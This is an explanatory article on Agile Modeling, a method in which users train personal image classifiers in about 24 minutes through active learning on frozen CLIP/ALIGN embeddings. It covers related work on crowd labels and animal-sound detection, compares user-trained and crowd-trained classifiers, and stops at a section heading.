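# Agile Modeling: Ranjay Krishna and Google researchers on image classifiers that users train in minutes

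## Whose labels should an image classifier learn from, and what is Krishna's answer?

Agile Modeling is an approach to image classification in which the person who wants a classifier also supplies its training labels. Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues defined the problem in *Agile Modeling*, a paper at the 2023 International Conference on Computer Vision, and built a prototype that lets someone who has never done machine learning turn an idea into a working classifier in under 30 minutes. Seventeen of the 18 authors worked at Google Research. The other, Ranjay Krishna, is a computer vision researcher at the University of Washington who argues in his writing and teaching that people should take part in training AI systems.

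The paper's running example is "gourmet tuna". A graduate student may think that a well-made tuna sandwich qualifies, and a sushi chef may disagree. If the chef wants a program that finds pictures of gourmet tuna to give her ideas, one that learned the concept from the student will show her sandwiches she doesn't want. Gourmet tuna is a subjective concept, meaning a visual category whose boundary reasonable people disagree about. "Healthy dish" is another, whereas people disagree little, if at all, about what counts as a "zebra".

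### Terms and measures

The chef needs a binary classifier, a model that decides whether an image belongs to a concept, usually by computing a score and comparing it with a threshold. The model learns from labelled examples, which in computer vision normally come from a crowd. Paid workers on a platform such as Amazon Mechanical Turk follow written instructions to judge each image, and the majority vote becomes the label. ImageNet, the dataset behind much of the field's progress, reached its 14 million images after people had annotated more than 160 million. Krishna puts the number of workers at 50,000 in *The humans-in-the-loop*, a lecture from a course he taught at the University of Washington in 2023.

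An embedding is a list of numbers that represents an image or a text, with similar items close together. CLIP and ALIGN, two models from 2021, place images and texts in one shared space, where the words "seared tuna" lie near photographs of seared tuna. A zero-shot classifier uses this space to accept every image whose embedding is close enough to that of the concept's name or description, so nobody has to label anything. The drawback is that the chef and the student get the same classifier from the same two words.

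Active learning trains a model in rounds to make good use of a small number of labels. Before each round, the program picks the unlabelled images whose labels should help the model most, often those for which its current prediction is least certain. A person labels them, and the model trains again.

Precision is the share of accepted images that belong to the concept. Recall is the share of the concept's images that the classifier accepts. If a collection holds 80 pictures of gourmet tuna by the chef's standard, and a classifier accepts 50 pictures, 40 of which meet that standard, precision is 40/50 = 0.8 and recall is 40/80 = 0.5. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, here 2 × 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.8 + 0.5), or about 0.62. All three figures change with the threshold. AUC PR, the area under the precision-recall curve, covers every threshold. It runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when every member of the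 concept ranks above every non-member. For a random ranking, it is roughly the share of members in the test images.

These numbers are meaningful only once someone has decided which answers are correct. If the student graded the same 50 pictures, the precision would be different.

### The crowd, the jury and the user

Most researchers use the majority label from a crowd, often without stating that they have made a choice. This works well for a concept like "zebra", where most disagreements are slips that a vote removes because different workers make different ones. Crowd workers are also more consistent than their reputation suggests. In his lecture, Krishna reports a study of 815 long-term workers, each of whom strayed on average only 3% from their own mean quality. But majority voting also removes considered opinions that most workers don't share. If most workers think a neat sandwich is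 gourmet, the chef's view is dropped from the data as though it were an error.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution* (2021), Gordon, Zhou and colleagues separate noise from real disagreement. They estimate how consistent each annotator's own labels are, use this to filter out noise, and then compare a model's predictions with individual annotators' stable opinions instead of the majority label. On a task of detecting toxic comments, this correction lowered the model's ROC AUC, another measure of ranking on which chance gives 0.5, from 0.95 to 0.73. The model had looked nearly perfect because the usual test measures agreement with the majority and leaves out the opinions of outvoted annotators.

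*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), a second paper from the same group, builds a classifier on this idea. A model learns to predict how each labeler in a dataset would judge a new item. The practitioner then composes a jury by giving seats to labelers with chosen characteristics. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit that composition, predicts their decisions and combines them into a verdict. Somebody always decides whose judgement prevails, and the best argument for a jury is that this person has to write the decision down, where others can dispute it. But the method needs a dataset in which people from the relevant groups have already labelled similar items, and no such dataset exists for one chef's private concept.

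Stretcu and colleagues have the individual user provide the labels, because no one has higher authority over a personal concept. When the chef and the crowd disagree about a picture, they are applying different concepts under the same name. This can happen even with concepts that look objective. A participant in their study whose concept was "stop sign" accepted only signs standing in traffic and rejected drawings, stickers and posters, because the definition was meant for a self-driving car, which should react only to real signs. Crowd workers would make that distinction only if someone told them to. In their experiments, the user's labels produced better classifiers than the crowd's on the harder concepts, as measured against the user's own ratings.

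The case for learning from the user's labels is strongest when the user is also the one who lives with the results, and it weakens as the classifier affects more people. Nobody is harmed if others disagree with how the chef's picture search classifies sandwiches. But a content moderator who trains an "offensive image" classifier on his own ratings and uses it to remove posts imposes his standard on thousands of people who had no say in it. A high AUC PR against his labels would not justify this, since it would show only that the classifier applies his standard accurately. The comment toxicity task that Gordon and colleagues examined raises the same problem, and a jury with a declared composition has a better claim to set its labels than any single rater. The self-driving car is an intermediate case, because its definition of a stop sign affects everyone at the junction, and road safety justifies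 that definition regardless of the rater's preferences.

### Krishna's work before Agile Modeling

Krishna approached this question through his work on crowdsourced labels. *Visual Intelligence through Human Interaction*, a book chapter by Krishna, Gordon and colleagues (2021), describes three projects that improve the supply of human judgements to computer vision. In one, paid workers watch images go by at a tenth of a second each and press a key when they see, say, a dog. They react late and miss some, so the method shows the images to several workers in different orders and models the delay of each key press to work out which image prompted it. Five workers at this speed matched the 97% precision of three workers who voted at their own pace of 1.7 seconds an image, which cut the total labour per image from 5.1 seconds to 0.5. Recall was lower, but the researchers accepted this because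 unlabelled images are plentiful.

In another project, they used a program to ask Instagram users about their own photographs, and it learned which compliment or justification to add to its questions. The response rate rose from 15.8% for the bare questions to 58.1%. The remaining project measures how realistic people find computer-generated images. In all three, people supply judgements for a model whose purpose someone else has set. In the chapter's conclusion, however, the authors complain that the tasks which guide vision research often yield models that "don't fit end-users' needs as hoped", and they call on specialists in human-computer interaction to help set those tasks.

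Krishna, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Socially situated artificial intelligence enables learning from human interaction*, took the Instagram idea much further. They liken ordinary training to locking a system in a room with a stack of books, where it can never learn a concept that the books leave out. Their alternative was a program that posted questions under people's photographs, extracted answers from the replies and used them to train a vision model. It chose its questions so as to maximize a weighted sum of two rewards:

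R = α · R_interaction + (1 − α) · R_knowledge, with α between 0 and 1.

The knowledge reward was high when the vision model was uncertain of the answer. The interaction reward came from a classifier trained on earlier exchanges to predict which questions people answer. With α at zero, the formula reduces to conventional active learning, which assumes that somebody will answer every request. Because the number of possible sentences is enormous, the program searched a compressed representation of realistic human questions instead of composing questions word by word.

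The share of questions that got an informative reply rose from 22% to 33% over eight months and 236,000 questions. When human editors reworded the questions, the share reached 37%. The vision model's accuracy rose from 18.13% to 39.44% on a test set of about 50,000 questions about social media images. The same number of labels from existing datasets raised it only from 11.24% to 17.45%, although that comparison favours the Instagram data, which resemble the test images more closely.

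The control agents show why both rewards were necessary. One that pursued only the knowledge reward asked nearly 275,000 questions and received 30,000 replies, against 70,000 for the full system, and its accuracy levelled off at 31.4%. It had drifted towards long, difficult questions, such as whether some tools were meant for left-handed or right-handed people. Another agent, with only the interaction reward, got the most replies of all by asking about colours and the time of day, and its vision model did not improve. A baseline that was free to compose any sentence became incoherent, and the researchers halted it. (The response rates of the baseline and the knowledge-only agent ended at 6% and 12.3%, but the paper is inconsistent about which figure belongs to which.)

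This program was far from a personal classifier, since it learned from single exchanges with a huge number of people, while Agile Modeling relies on hundreds of answers from one. The test answers came from Mechanical Turk annotators, so a crowd still decided what was correct. Citing earlier research, Krishna and colleagues write in the paper that users do not want to be "simple oracles" who provide label after label. That objection also applies to Agile Modeling, which asks a user to rate some 600 images one at a time. The chef may be more willing to do this than the Instagram users, because she gets a classifier and they gained nothing from their answers. But in the Agile Modeling study, the researchers gave volunteers the names of their concepts, so the study provides little evidence of how long people would persist with a need of their own.

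In his 2023 course, Krishna named the general idea "interaction-centric AI". *The challenge with interacting with models* divides AI research by its goals. Model-centric AI aims for accuracy, and data-centric AI aims to get more out of less data, with active learning as its typical product. Krishna urges a move to interaction-centric AI, which aims for success on new goals, "sometimes defined by user", and produces a useful model. In this approach, a person takes part directly in the training cycle, the model is expected to face inputs it has never seen, and it keeps improving as interactions accumulate.

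The "sometimes" is a real qualification, since the lecture's worked example is the Instagram program, whose goals the researchers had set. Krishna turns to the individual user in his closing list of open problems. He asks whether one person could design a reward model (a model that scores another model's outputs) from a few examples and so personalize a foundation model, a large pretrained system on which others build. His lecture on humans in the loop also ends by turning to users. After slides on crowd workers, first as a source of cheap and accurate labels and then as a labour force with careers of its own, he says that later lectures will cover "other humans-in-the-loop: the users".

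### From "domain experts" to "users"

Stretcu, Vendrow and colleagues (2023) posted the first version of Agile Modeling on 25 February 2023, with the subtitle "Image Classification with Domain Experts in the Loop" and 16 authors, not including Krishna. It described the typical user as a store manager or a clothing designer and called that person the "source of truth" for the concept. On 12 May, Stretcu and colleagues replaced it with a version that referred to users instead of domain experts and had the present subtitle, "From Concept to Classifier in Minutes". This version added Krishna and Giulia DeSalvo of Google as authors.

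Replacing "domain expert" with "user" changes the argument. An expert's labels count because the expert knows better, which implies that the concept has a correct definition. Accordingly, a caption in the first version defines gourmet tuna as elegant, prepared tuna dishes, with emphasis on the tuna. In the final paper, the same figure shows a student and a chef disagreeing, and neither is wrong, because a user's labels count when the concept is the user's own. "Users" also describes the participants better, since Stretcu and colleagues had asked 14 people "to play the role of a domain expert". The final paper reports the same 14 concepts and the same timings but calls the participants users.

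The final paper also draws a contrast that is missing from the first version. Stretcu and colleagues write that earlier human-in-the-loop work studied how human feedback can make a better model, while they study how to design a system that lets people build models reflecting their own needs. The two aims can use most of the same methods, including active learning, but they differ in who decides what "better" means. The paper cites five works as examples of the earlier approach in computer vision. Krishna, who is also a co-author of this paper, co-wrote all five, including the 2021 chapter and the Instagram experiment.

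The claim that a user's labels should count as the correct ones is a joint claim by 18 authors, with Krishna listed 17th. The three lead authors, Otilia Stretcu, Edward Vendrow and Kenji Hata, contributed equally and all worked at Google, Vendrow with a second affiliation at Stanford. Krishna may have prompted the change, since he joined in the revision that made it. The first version cites nothing by him, and the final one cites eight works that he co-wrote, besides the study of disagreement by Gordon and colleagues. But DeSalvo joined in the same revision, and the other 16 authors could have changed their minds. In his own lectures, Krishna makes the broader and weaker argument that people should be inside the training cycle and that the user may sometimes set the goal.

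His public remarks from 2025 and 2026 are about other topics. At the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a nonprofit in Seattle, he led the development of Molmo, a family of vision-language models, which take images and text and answer in text. When Ai2 presented Molmo 2 in December 2025, The Letter Two (2025) quoted him as saying he was most excited that a model with 7 billion parameters now outperformed the previous year's model with 72 billion. In March 2026, GeekWire reported that he was expected to join Mustafa Suleyman's AI organization at Microsoft while keeping his post at the University of Washington. In an April 2026 episode of the podcast Automated, *Ranjay Krishna on Why Robots Still Fail in the Real World* (2026), he discussed the data problem in robotics and why machines struggle to learn by observation and adapt to new environments.

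## How does a user get from an idea to a classifier in 24 minutes?

In Agile Modeling, the user only writes a few phrases and marks images as in or out of her concept. The prototype that Stretcu and colleagues built does the rest. It searches for images that match the phrases, and after the user rates 100 of them, it trains a classifier on those ratings. The user then rates 100 more images in each of five rounds of active learning.

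### From phrases to the first 100 images

The participant who built the "gourmet tuna" classifier wrote three positive phrases ("tuna sushi", "seared tuna" and "tuna sashimi") and four negative ones ("canned tuna", "tuna sandwich", "tuna fish" and "tuna fishing"). The program added the concept's own name as another positive phrase, for a total of eight. A positive phrase can describe the whole concept or one of its forms. A negative phrase names something that a model or a rater could confuse with the concept. The "pie chart" classifier used only one positive phrase and three negative ones, while the participant with "home fragrance" wrote 17 phrases and added the word "flickr" to the end of eight of them, presumably to find ordinary photographs instead of product shots.

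The images came from LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million pictures from the web. Stretcu and colleagues discarded the accompanying texts and set aside 100 million images for training and another 100 million for testing. CLIP or ALIGN turns each phrase into an embedding, and a search finds the 100 training images with the nearest embeddings. To save time, the search uses a tree to skip most of the collection and works with compressed copies of the embeddings. Eight phrases return at most 800 images, and the program draws 100 of them at random. Half of the phrases are negative, so about half of the drawn images should show tins, sandwiches and fishing trips.

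The user rates the pictures found with negative phrases herself, just like all the others. If she finds a fine dish among the results for "canned tuna", she can accept it. The negative phrases are meant to bring up near misses, which are more useful for training the classifier than pictures unrelated to tuna. The user sees one image at a time and answers yes or no, taking a median of 1.7 seconds per image.

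### Training a small network on frozen embeddings

Training is fast because the image embeddings are already computed and only a small network has to learn the user's concept. A large model, either CLIP or ALIGN, computes each image's embedding once, and the program stores it. The large model is frozen, meaning it doesn't change afterwards. The small network takes an embedding and returns the probability that the image belongs to the concept.

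For the first 100 ratings, this network has a single hidden layer of 16 units, because a bigger one could memorize so few examples. From the first round of active learning on, it has three hidden layers of 128 units. If an embedding has 512 numbers, a common size for CLIP, the network has roughly 8,000 adjustable weights at first and 99,000 later, compared with more than a hundred million in CLIP.

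The network learns by reducing a penalty called binary cross-entropy, which is −ln p for an image in the concept and −ln(1 − p) for one outside it, where p is the network's estimate of the probability that the image is in the concept. For a gourmet dish, the penalty is 0.05 if p = 0.95 and 0.65 if p = 0.52. The network goes through the training data ten times. To discourage memorizing, training switches off a random half of the hidden units at each step and also penalizes large weights.

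Nearly all the images the user rates show tuna or something close to it, but most of the collection shows other things. A network trained only on her ratings has no examples of trucks or bedrooms, so it may accept many of them. Even a 1% false acceptance rate would let in about a million of the 100 million images, while a concept that occurs in under 0.1% of them has fewer than 100,000 true matches. Stretcu and colleagues therefore add 500,000 random images and label them all negative without looking. They repeat the user's positives until these make up half of the training set. Her negatives make up a quarter, and the random images make up the remaining quarter.

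Some of the random labels are bound to be wrong. In an appendix, Stretcu and colleagues estimate that most of their concepts occur in fewer than 0.1% of images, so for those concepts at most about 500 of the 500,000 labels are wrong. That could be more than the number of positives the user has found, but the training mix limits the damage. Random images make up a quarter of the mix, so the wrong labels make up at most 0.025% of it, and the user's own positives carry at least 2,000 times as much weight. Even if a concept appeared in 2% of images, wrong labels would make up only 0.5% of the mix.

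Random negatives would not be enough by themselves. In *Learning Rare Category Classifiers on a Tight Labeling Budget* (2021), Mullapudi, Poms and colleagues found that random negatives did not produce an accurate first classifier, and that looking for negatives that resemble the positives worked better. Agile Modeling uses the negative phrases to find such images. Mullapudi and colleagues also labelled images as negative automatically, but only from the half of the collection that their current model ranked lowest. That precaution should avoid most of the wrong labels, and Stretcu and colleagues could have added it easily once they had a first model.

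### Choosing the next 100

The new classifier then scores a large pool of unlabelled images, and the program picks the 100 on which it is least decided. This is margin sampling. For an image x and a model with weights θ, the margin is

P_θ(ŷ₁ | x) − P_θ(ŷ₂ | x),

where ŷ₁ is the most probable class and ŷ₂ the second most probable. A binary classifier has only two classes, with probabilities p and 1 − p, so the margin is |p − (1 − p)| = |2p − 1|. An image with p = 0.52 has a margin of 0.04, and one with p = 0.95 has a margin of 0.90. The user will probably see the first and not the second. An image with p = 0.05 also has a margin of 0.90, so the program passes over obvious non-members as well. Two other common measures, entropy and least confidence, put the images in the same order when there are only two classes.

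For the chef, this means that after the first batch she mostly judges doubtful cases. Showing her more photos of perfect sashimi would waste her time, because the classifier already accepts those. More elaborate methods also try to vary each batch, so that she doesn't get 100 versions of the same doubtful dish. Stretcu and colleagues ruled out methods that need heavy optimization, because the user has to wait while they run.

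### Where the 24 minutes go

Stretcu and colleagues report an average of 24 minutes for one initial model and five rounds of active learning. Their timings for the separate steps add up to the same figure.

| Step | Time per step | Repetitions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating 100 images | 2 min 49 s | 6 | 16 min 54 s |
| Selecting images from a pool of 10 million | 58.6 s | 5 | 4 min 53 s |
| Training | 23.1 s | 6 | 2 min 19 s |
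| All steps | | | 24 min 6 s |

The user's own rating takes 70% of the time, so a faster computer would help only a little. *Modeling Collaborator* (Toubal, Avinash and colleagues, 2024) later tried to have language models do this rating instead. Rating speed varied a lot between people. Someone one standard deviation slower than average would take 3 minutes 47 seconds per batch and finish in just under 30 minutes.

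The first classifier is ready after 3 minutes 12 seconds and the second after 7 minutes 23 seconds. Stretcu and colleagues also write that a user's classifier beats the zero-shot one within 5 minutes, but neither time matches that figure. The closest match is the 5 minutes 38 seconds the user spends rating 200 images, which excludes computing time. With ALIGN embeddings, the first classifier already beat the zero-shot one, but with CLIP it took the second. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds of active learning, so a user in a hurry could stop after about 16 minutes.

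The 24 minutes don't include writing the phrases and searching for the first images, which nobody timed, or computing the embeddings for the whole collection beforehand. Computing them for 100 million images is a large job, but the same embeddings serve every later user and concept. The selection step also ran on only 10 million images, a tenth of the training collection. If its time grew in proportion, selecting from all 100 million would take nearly 10 minutes a round and bring the total to about 68 minutes, unless the program used more processors. A tenth of the collection is probably enough for most concepts, since one that occurs in 0.01% of images would still have 1,000 examples there.

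### Batch size, selection rule and embedding

Stretcu and colleagues tested three of their design choices, starting with batch sizes of 50, 100 and 200 images. For the same number of ratings, smaller batches gave better classifiers, especially early on, because the model is updated more often and each batch is selected using the latest version. But the user waits about 82 seconds per round for selection and training. Splitting the five rounds of 100 into ten rounds of 50 would add almost 7 minutes of waiting, so they chose 100 as a compromise.

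They then replaced margin sampling with the rule of Mullapudi and colleagues. This rule shows the user the images most likely to be positive while she has found fewer positives than negatives, and images near the margin otherwise. Mullapudi and colleagues needed it because they started with as few as five positive images of a category that made up less than 0.1% of the data. In the Agile Modeling test, the two rules performed about equally well on average. Margin sampling did better on "healthy dish" and "hand pointing", and the other rule did better on "block tower". Stretcu and colleagues suggest that their first model was already good enough for margin sampling to find a fair balance of positives and negatives. The phrases must have helped, because they supply positives before any model exists.

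This tested only the selection rule. The full method of Mullapudi and colleagues also retrains the large network periodically, because they think features that never adapt to the task limit a classifier's accuracy. Stretcu and colleagues skipped this retraining for speed and did not measure how that affected accuracy.

The choice of embedding mattered far more than the selection rule. The final classifiers reached an average AUC PR of 0.68 with CLIP and 0.76 with ALIGN. The user does the same work in both cases, so a better frozen model improves such a system more than a cleverer way of picking images. The general design is still in use. *Conformal Cross-Modal Active Learning* (2026) describes a method that trains a linear classifier on a frozen image model, and compares that method with eleven others, including margin sampling.

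### The same loop for animal sounds

Ecologists leave recorders in forests and on reefs for months and collect far more audio than anyone can listen to. Dumoulin, Stretcu and colleagues (2025) adapted Agile Modeling to this problem in *The Search for Squawk*. Stretcu shared first authorship, and Krishna was not involved. They kept the main idea of computing embeddings once, freezing them, and training a small classifier as a person rates examples. Their embeddings came from models trained largely to recognize birdsong, which can't embed text. So the user starts with an example clip instead of a phrase, and the program finds the clips with the nearest embeddings.

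The classifier is also a simpler, linear one. It multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight and adds the results to get a score z. The probability is p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), so a score of zero corresponds to p = 0.5, and picking the clips with scores nearest zero amounts to margin sampling.

In simulations, however, Dumoulin and colleagues got the best results from a rule that takes the ten highest-scoring clips and adds others from across the score quantiles (equal-sized groups of clips ordered by score). The top clips are the most likely to contain a rare call. The others give the user a sample of the remaining clips, including calls that the classifier wrongly scores low.

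The three field studies did not follow this recipe exactly. On Christmas Island, researchers studying which sites birds occupied chose the clips with scores nearest zero. In Hawai'i, they trained a classifier without active-learning rounds to detect the calls of young birds, a sign of breeding success. The third study looked for unidentified sounds on Indonesian coral reefs. Its results table lists seven sounds and a lowest ROC AUC of 0.968, but the text gives nine sounds and a minimum of 0.98. The field studies therefore support using frozen embeddings and quick rating, but the evidence for the new selection rule comes from the simulations.

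A high ROC AUC can also mislead when the sound is rare. Bordoux, Parcerisas and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid fish sound detection using human-in-the-loop deep learning*, saw this when they tried the method on two sounds from the southern North Sea that they believe fish make. ROC AUC was high from the start, while precision and recall were still poor. Their test was a hard one. They began with one example of each sound, and the sounds occurred in only 0.65% and 0.20% of the five-second windows in their test recordings. After 300 labels and less than two hours of work per sound, the detectors had these scores:

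| Sound | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUC PR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Downsweep", Dutch harbour | 0.53 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| "Jackhammer", Belgian waters | 0.38 | 0.998 | 0.55 | 0.88 |

A precision of 0.53 is too low for counting fish calls automatically, but the detector is still a very good filter. More than half of the windows it picks out contain the sound, compared with fewer than one in 150 in the raw recordings. The jackhammer figures are less certain because that test set had only 18 positive windows. When Bordoux and colleagues applied the same detector to recordings from another year and season, its AUC PR fell to 0.68.

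They also compared two ways of choosing clips. Picking clips near the decision boundary worked, but picking the most confident ones from both ends of the scale gave a precision close to zero. Bordoux and colleagues contrast this with the earlier simulations, in which high-scoring clips had helped. The rule that performed best in those simulations also picked clips from the middle of the scale, which the failed method did not, so the two results conflict less than they appear to.

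Two of their other tests are relevant to the design for images. Changing the ratio of positives to negatives from 1:1 to 1:2 or 1:5 made no difference to AUC PR, which suggests that the exact half, quarter and quarter mix may not matter much either. They also trained a full network from scratch on the clips the loop had collected. Its AUC PR was 0.70 and 0.90 for the two sounds, almost the same as with the frozen model, so freezing did little harm here. But this is a weak comparison, because 300 labels are few for training a network from scratch, and they did not try adapting the pretrained model.

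The broadest comparison of selection rules comes from a 2026 competition, which McEwen, Kurinchi-Vendhan and colleagues (2026) describe in *BioDCASE*. It compared 14 rules on four sets of bird and whale recordings, with the same frozen embeddings and a limit of 500 labels. The score was average precision, a measure similar to AUC PR, averaged over species and over the course of labelling. Margin sampling scored 0.408 and random choice 0.401, but margin sampling was ahead on only one of the four sets, the bird recordings with the fewest calls per clip. The winning rule, which combines uncertainty with variety, scored 0.507. Spreading the choice across score quantiles did not help by itself, since two rules that did this scored below random choice.

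This is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to doubt that margin sampling is the best rule for Agile Modeling, where Stretcu and colleagues never compared it with a rule that seeks variety. The competition's classifiers had to recognize between 7 and 41 kinds of call at once, and margin sampling averaged its uncertainty over all of them, whereas an Agile Modeling classifier has to recognize only one rare concept. Random choice would also work badly for gourmet tuna, since a random batch of 100 images would usually contain none. The winning rule took about a second to choose from pools averaging roughly 10,000 clips. At that rate, the chef would wait some 17 minutes per round for 10 million images. A program could avoid this wait by first shortlisting doubtful images and then looking for variety only among those.

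Better embeddings are the simpler improvement for sounds too. The competition used Perch 2.0, a model trained on 14,597 species. *Perch 2.0 transfers 'whale' to underwater tasks* (Burns, Harrell and colleagues, 2025) found that the model generally beat the alternatives at recognizing marine mammals from a few labelled examples, even though its training data included almost no recordings of them.

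## Do these classifiers match the user better than the alternatives?

On all 14 concepts in the study, the user's classifier ranked images better than a zero-shot classifier. Its lead over classifiers trained on crowd labels was much smaller. When both were trained on the same number of labels, that lead was no larger on hard concepts than on easy ones, although the paper presents hard concepts as where users matter most.

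### The user study

Stretcu and colleagues asked practitioners to suggest concepts, kept 14 that people could interpret in several ways, and gave each, with a brief description, to a different volunteer aged 18 to 54. According to the paper, none of the volunteers performed any machine learning engineering tasks, but this describes their part in the study and leaves open whether they had a technical background. The claim that anyone could do the same therefore rests more on how simple the tasks are than on who the volunteers were.

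Toubal and colleagues, who reused the 14 concepts, list the resulting definitions in an appendix. Some are plain and others are quite personal. Any image with a pie chart counts as "pie chart", but a "healthy dish" has to be low in carbohydrates. A stop sign counts if a construction worker is holding it, but not if it appears on an advertising banner, even in traffic.

Each user rated between 556 and 832 images reserved for testing. The average was about 670, more than the 600 each user had rated to train the classifier. The users' test ratings count as the correct answers in every comparison below except the ImageNet simulation, which had no user.

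### Compared with the concept's name alone

With CLIP, the zero-shot classifier's AUC PR averaged 0.55 over the 14 concepts, against 0.68 for the users' final classifiers. Stretcu and colleagues report that the user's classifier outperforms the zero-shot one by at least 3% after 5 minutes and 16% after 24, but they don't say whether these are percentage points or relative gains. Relative gains fit the other figures better. The improvement with CLIP is 13 points, or 24% of the zero-shot score, so 16 points can't be the minimum for both CLIP and ALIGN, the other embedding. A relative gain of 16% can be the minimum if the zero-shot average with ALIGN was about 0.66. The five-minute figure is true only for ALIGN at best, because with CLIP the user doesn't beat the zero-shot classifier until the second classifier is trained.

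Zero-shot CLIP is also easy to beat on these test images. Toubal and colleagues measured its average F1 at 0.62, and a program that accepted every test image would score about 0.60. Replacing the concept's name with a longer description written by a language model didn't raise the score. PaLI-X, a vision-language model that they asked whether each image showed the concept, reached 0.72. So the user's ratings clearly contain information that the name does not, but a better model can recover some of it without any ratings.

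To cover more concepts, Stretcu and colleagues ran a simulation on 100 classes from ImageNet21k, a version of ImageNet with 21,000 classes. The dataset's labels replaced the user, and each class's name and dictionary definition replaced her phrases. They drew 50 easy classes at random from the 1,000 in common use. They took the 50 hard classes, such as "buffer" and "case", from those that had several subclasses and more than one name and were not animals or plants.

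The zero-shot score with ALIGN was 0.29 on the easy classes and 0.11 on the hard ones, and the paper reports a 20% boost from 600 labels. This probably means 20 percentage points, which would roughly double the average score of 0.20. A relative gain of 20% would only raise it to 0.24, and the axis of the published plot runs up to 0.50. The result is good evidence that the procedure can learn many different categories from 600 labels, but it doesn't show that the classifiers match a user's judgment, because the labels were fixed in advance and didn't represent any particular person's view.

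### Compared with crowd workers

For the crowd comparison, Stretcu and colleagues paid workers to label images for the same concepts, with three votes per image. The workers read a description of each concept and looked at examples of images that did and did not belong to it. The user supplied the description and examples, having noted difficult cases during her own labelling. The experiment therefore measures how much of a concept is lost when the user explains it to others in writing.

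The crowd labelled 600 images in one version, the same number as the user, and 3,000 in the other. It labelled the larger set in batches of 500, which took 9,000 individual judgements. The 2023 paper plots the results. Toubal and colleagues later trained models on these labels with slightly different settings and published a score for every concept. The table gives their AUC PR scores, all with CLIP embeddings, next to the 2023 zero-shot scores and the share of test images that the user accepted.

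| Concept | Accepted by user | Zero-shot | User, 600 | Crowd, 600 | Crowd, 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hard** | | | | | |
| Gourmet tuna | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Healthy dish | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.47 |
| Hand pointing | 0.34 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| Astronaut | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Block tower | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| Home fragrance | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
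| Stop sign | 0.44 | 0.51 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| *Average* | 0.36 | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| **Easy** | | | | | |
| Emergency service | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.78 |
| In-ear headphones | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Single sneaker | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Dance | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.81 |
| Pie chart | 0.42 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| Hair coloring | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
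| Arts and crafts | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| *Average* | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.77 |

The averages agree with the 2023 paper. The user column averages 0.68 over all concepts, the same figure Stretcu and colleagues give for CLIP. Results for single concepts agree less well. Stretcu and colleagues name hair coloring as a case where extra crowd labels overtook the user, but in the table the user is slightly ahead. A difference of a few hundredths on one concept can evidently depend on the training settings.

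With 600 labels each, the user leads the crowd by 0.02 on the hard concepts and by 0.04 on the easy ones. The lead on the hard concepts comes from stop sign (0.13) and healthy dish (0.10). On the other five, the crowd is ahead by an average of 0.01 to 0.02. The definitions of stop sign and healthy dish differ from common usage, so a worker who skimmed the instructions could easily accept a cartoon stop sign or a bowl of wholegrain pasta. Even on gourmet tuna, the user and the crowd are practically tied.

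Stretcu and colleagues write that the user's classifier is better on hard concepts even when the crowd labels five times as many images. The table supports this, at 0.60 against 0.54. The contrast with easy concepts comes from the additional crowd labels, which raised the crowd classifier's average from 0.72 to 0.77 on easy concepts but lowered it from 0.57 to 0.54 on hard ones. One explanation is that more labels cancel out random errors but reinforce a shared misunderstanding. If most workers accept a dish that the user rejects, the classifier learns that mistake more thoroughly from 3,000 labels than from 600.

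This may explain why the score for gourmet tuna fell from 0.51 to 0.35, below that of the zero-shot classifier. It is a less convincing explanation for block tower, which fell from 0.58 to 0.45, because "a toy tower of Lego or wooden blocks" is a hard definition to misunderstand. The score for home fragrance rose from 0.60 to 0.69. The average is uncertain because there are only seven hard concepts and their scores changed so irregularly. The user's lead of 0.06 over the larger crowd has a standard error of about 0.04, so another seven concepts could plausibly have shown no lead.

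The batch size may also have made the crowd's classifiers worse. Smaller batches had given better classifiers for the same number of labels, so thirty batches of 100 might have done better than six of 500.

The average score improved again when Stretcu and colleagues combined the two sources of labels, following the user's 600 ratings with one more round of 500 images rated by the crowd. Switching from CLIP to ALIGN raised the users' average by 0.08, more than twice the users' 0.03 lead over the crowd with the same number of labels.

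### What makes a concept hard

Stretcu and colleagues classed a concept as hard if zero-shot CLIP scored low on it, so that difficulty would not depend on whether a user or a crowd did the rating. But the zero-shot score is calculated from the user's test ratings, and it depends heavily on the share of images she accepted. That share, which is roughly the score a random ranking would get, averages 0.36 for the hard concepts and 0.52 for the easy ones. The zero-shot scores average 0.47 and 0.63, so CLIP does about 0.11 better than chance in both groups.

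Subtracting chance is a crude correction, because a concept with many positives has less room to improve on chance. But the gap between the groups is still small as a share of that room, with the hard group at 17% and the easy group at 22%. The hard and easy groups differ mostly in how many positives their concepts have in the test set, with fewer in the hard group.

The division into easy and hard concepts also does not separate subjective concepts from objective ones. In the first version of the paper, Stretcu and colleagues gave "astronaut" and "stop sign" as examples of more objective concepts, but both were in the hard group. They listed "arts and crafts" among the concepts that were subjective or visually varied, but it was the easiest of all. The results on hard concepts are therefore weak evidence that users matter most when a concept is subjective.

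A more direct measure would be how often people disagree about the same images. Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, trace ambiguity in image labels partly to unclear pictures and partly to the raters' backgrounds and experiences. Agile Modeling is about the second source, which a zero-shot score can't isolate. Three workers had voted on every crowd image, so Stretcu and colleagues could have measured disagreement by the share of split votes, without collecting more data.

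### One user per concept

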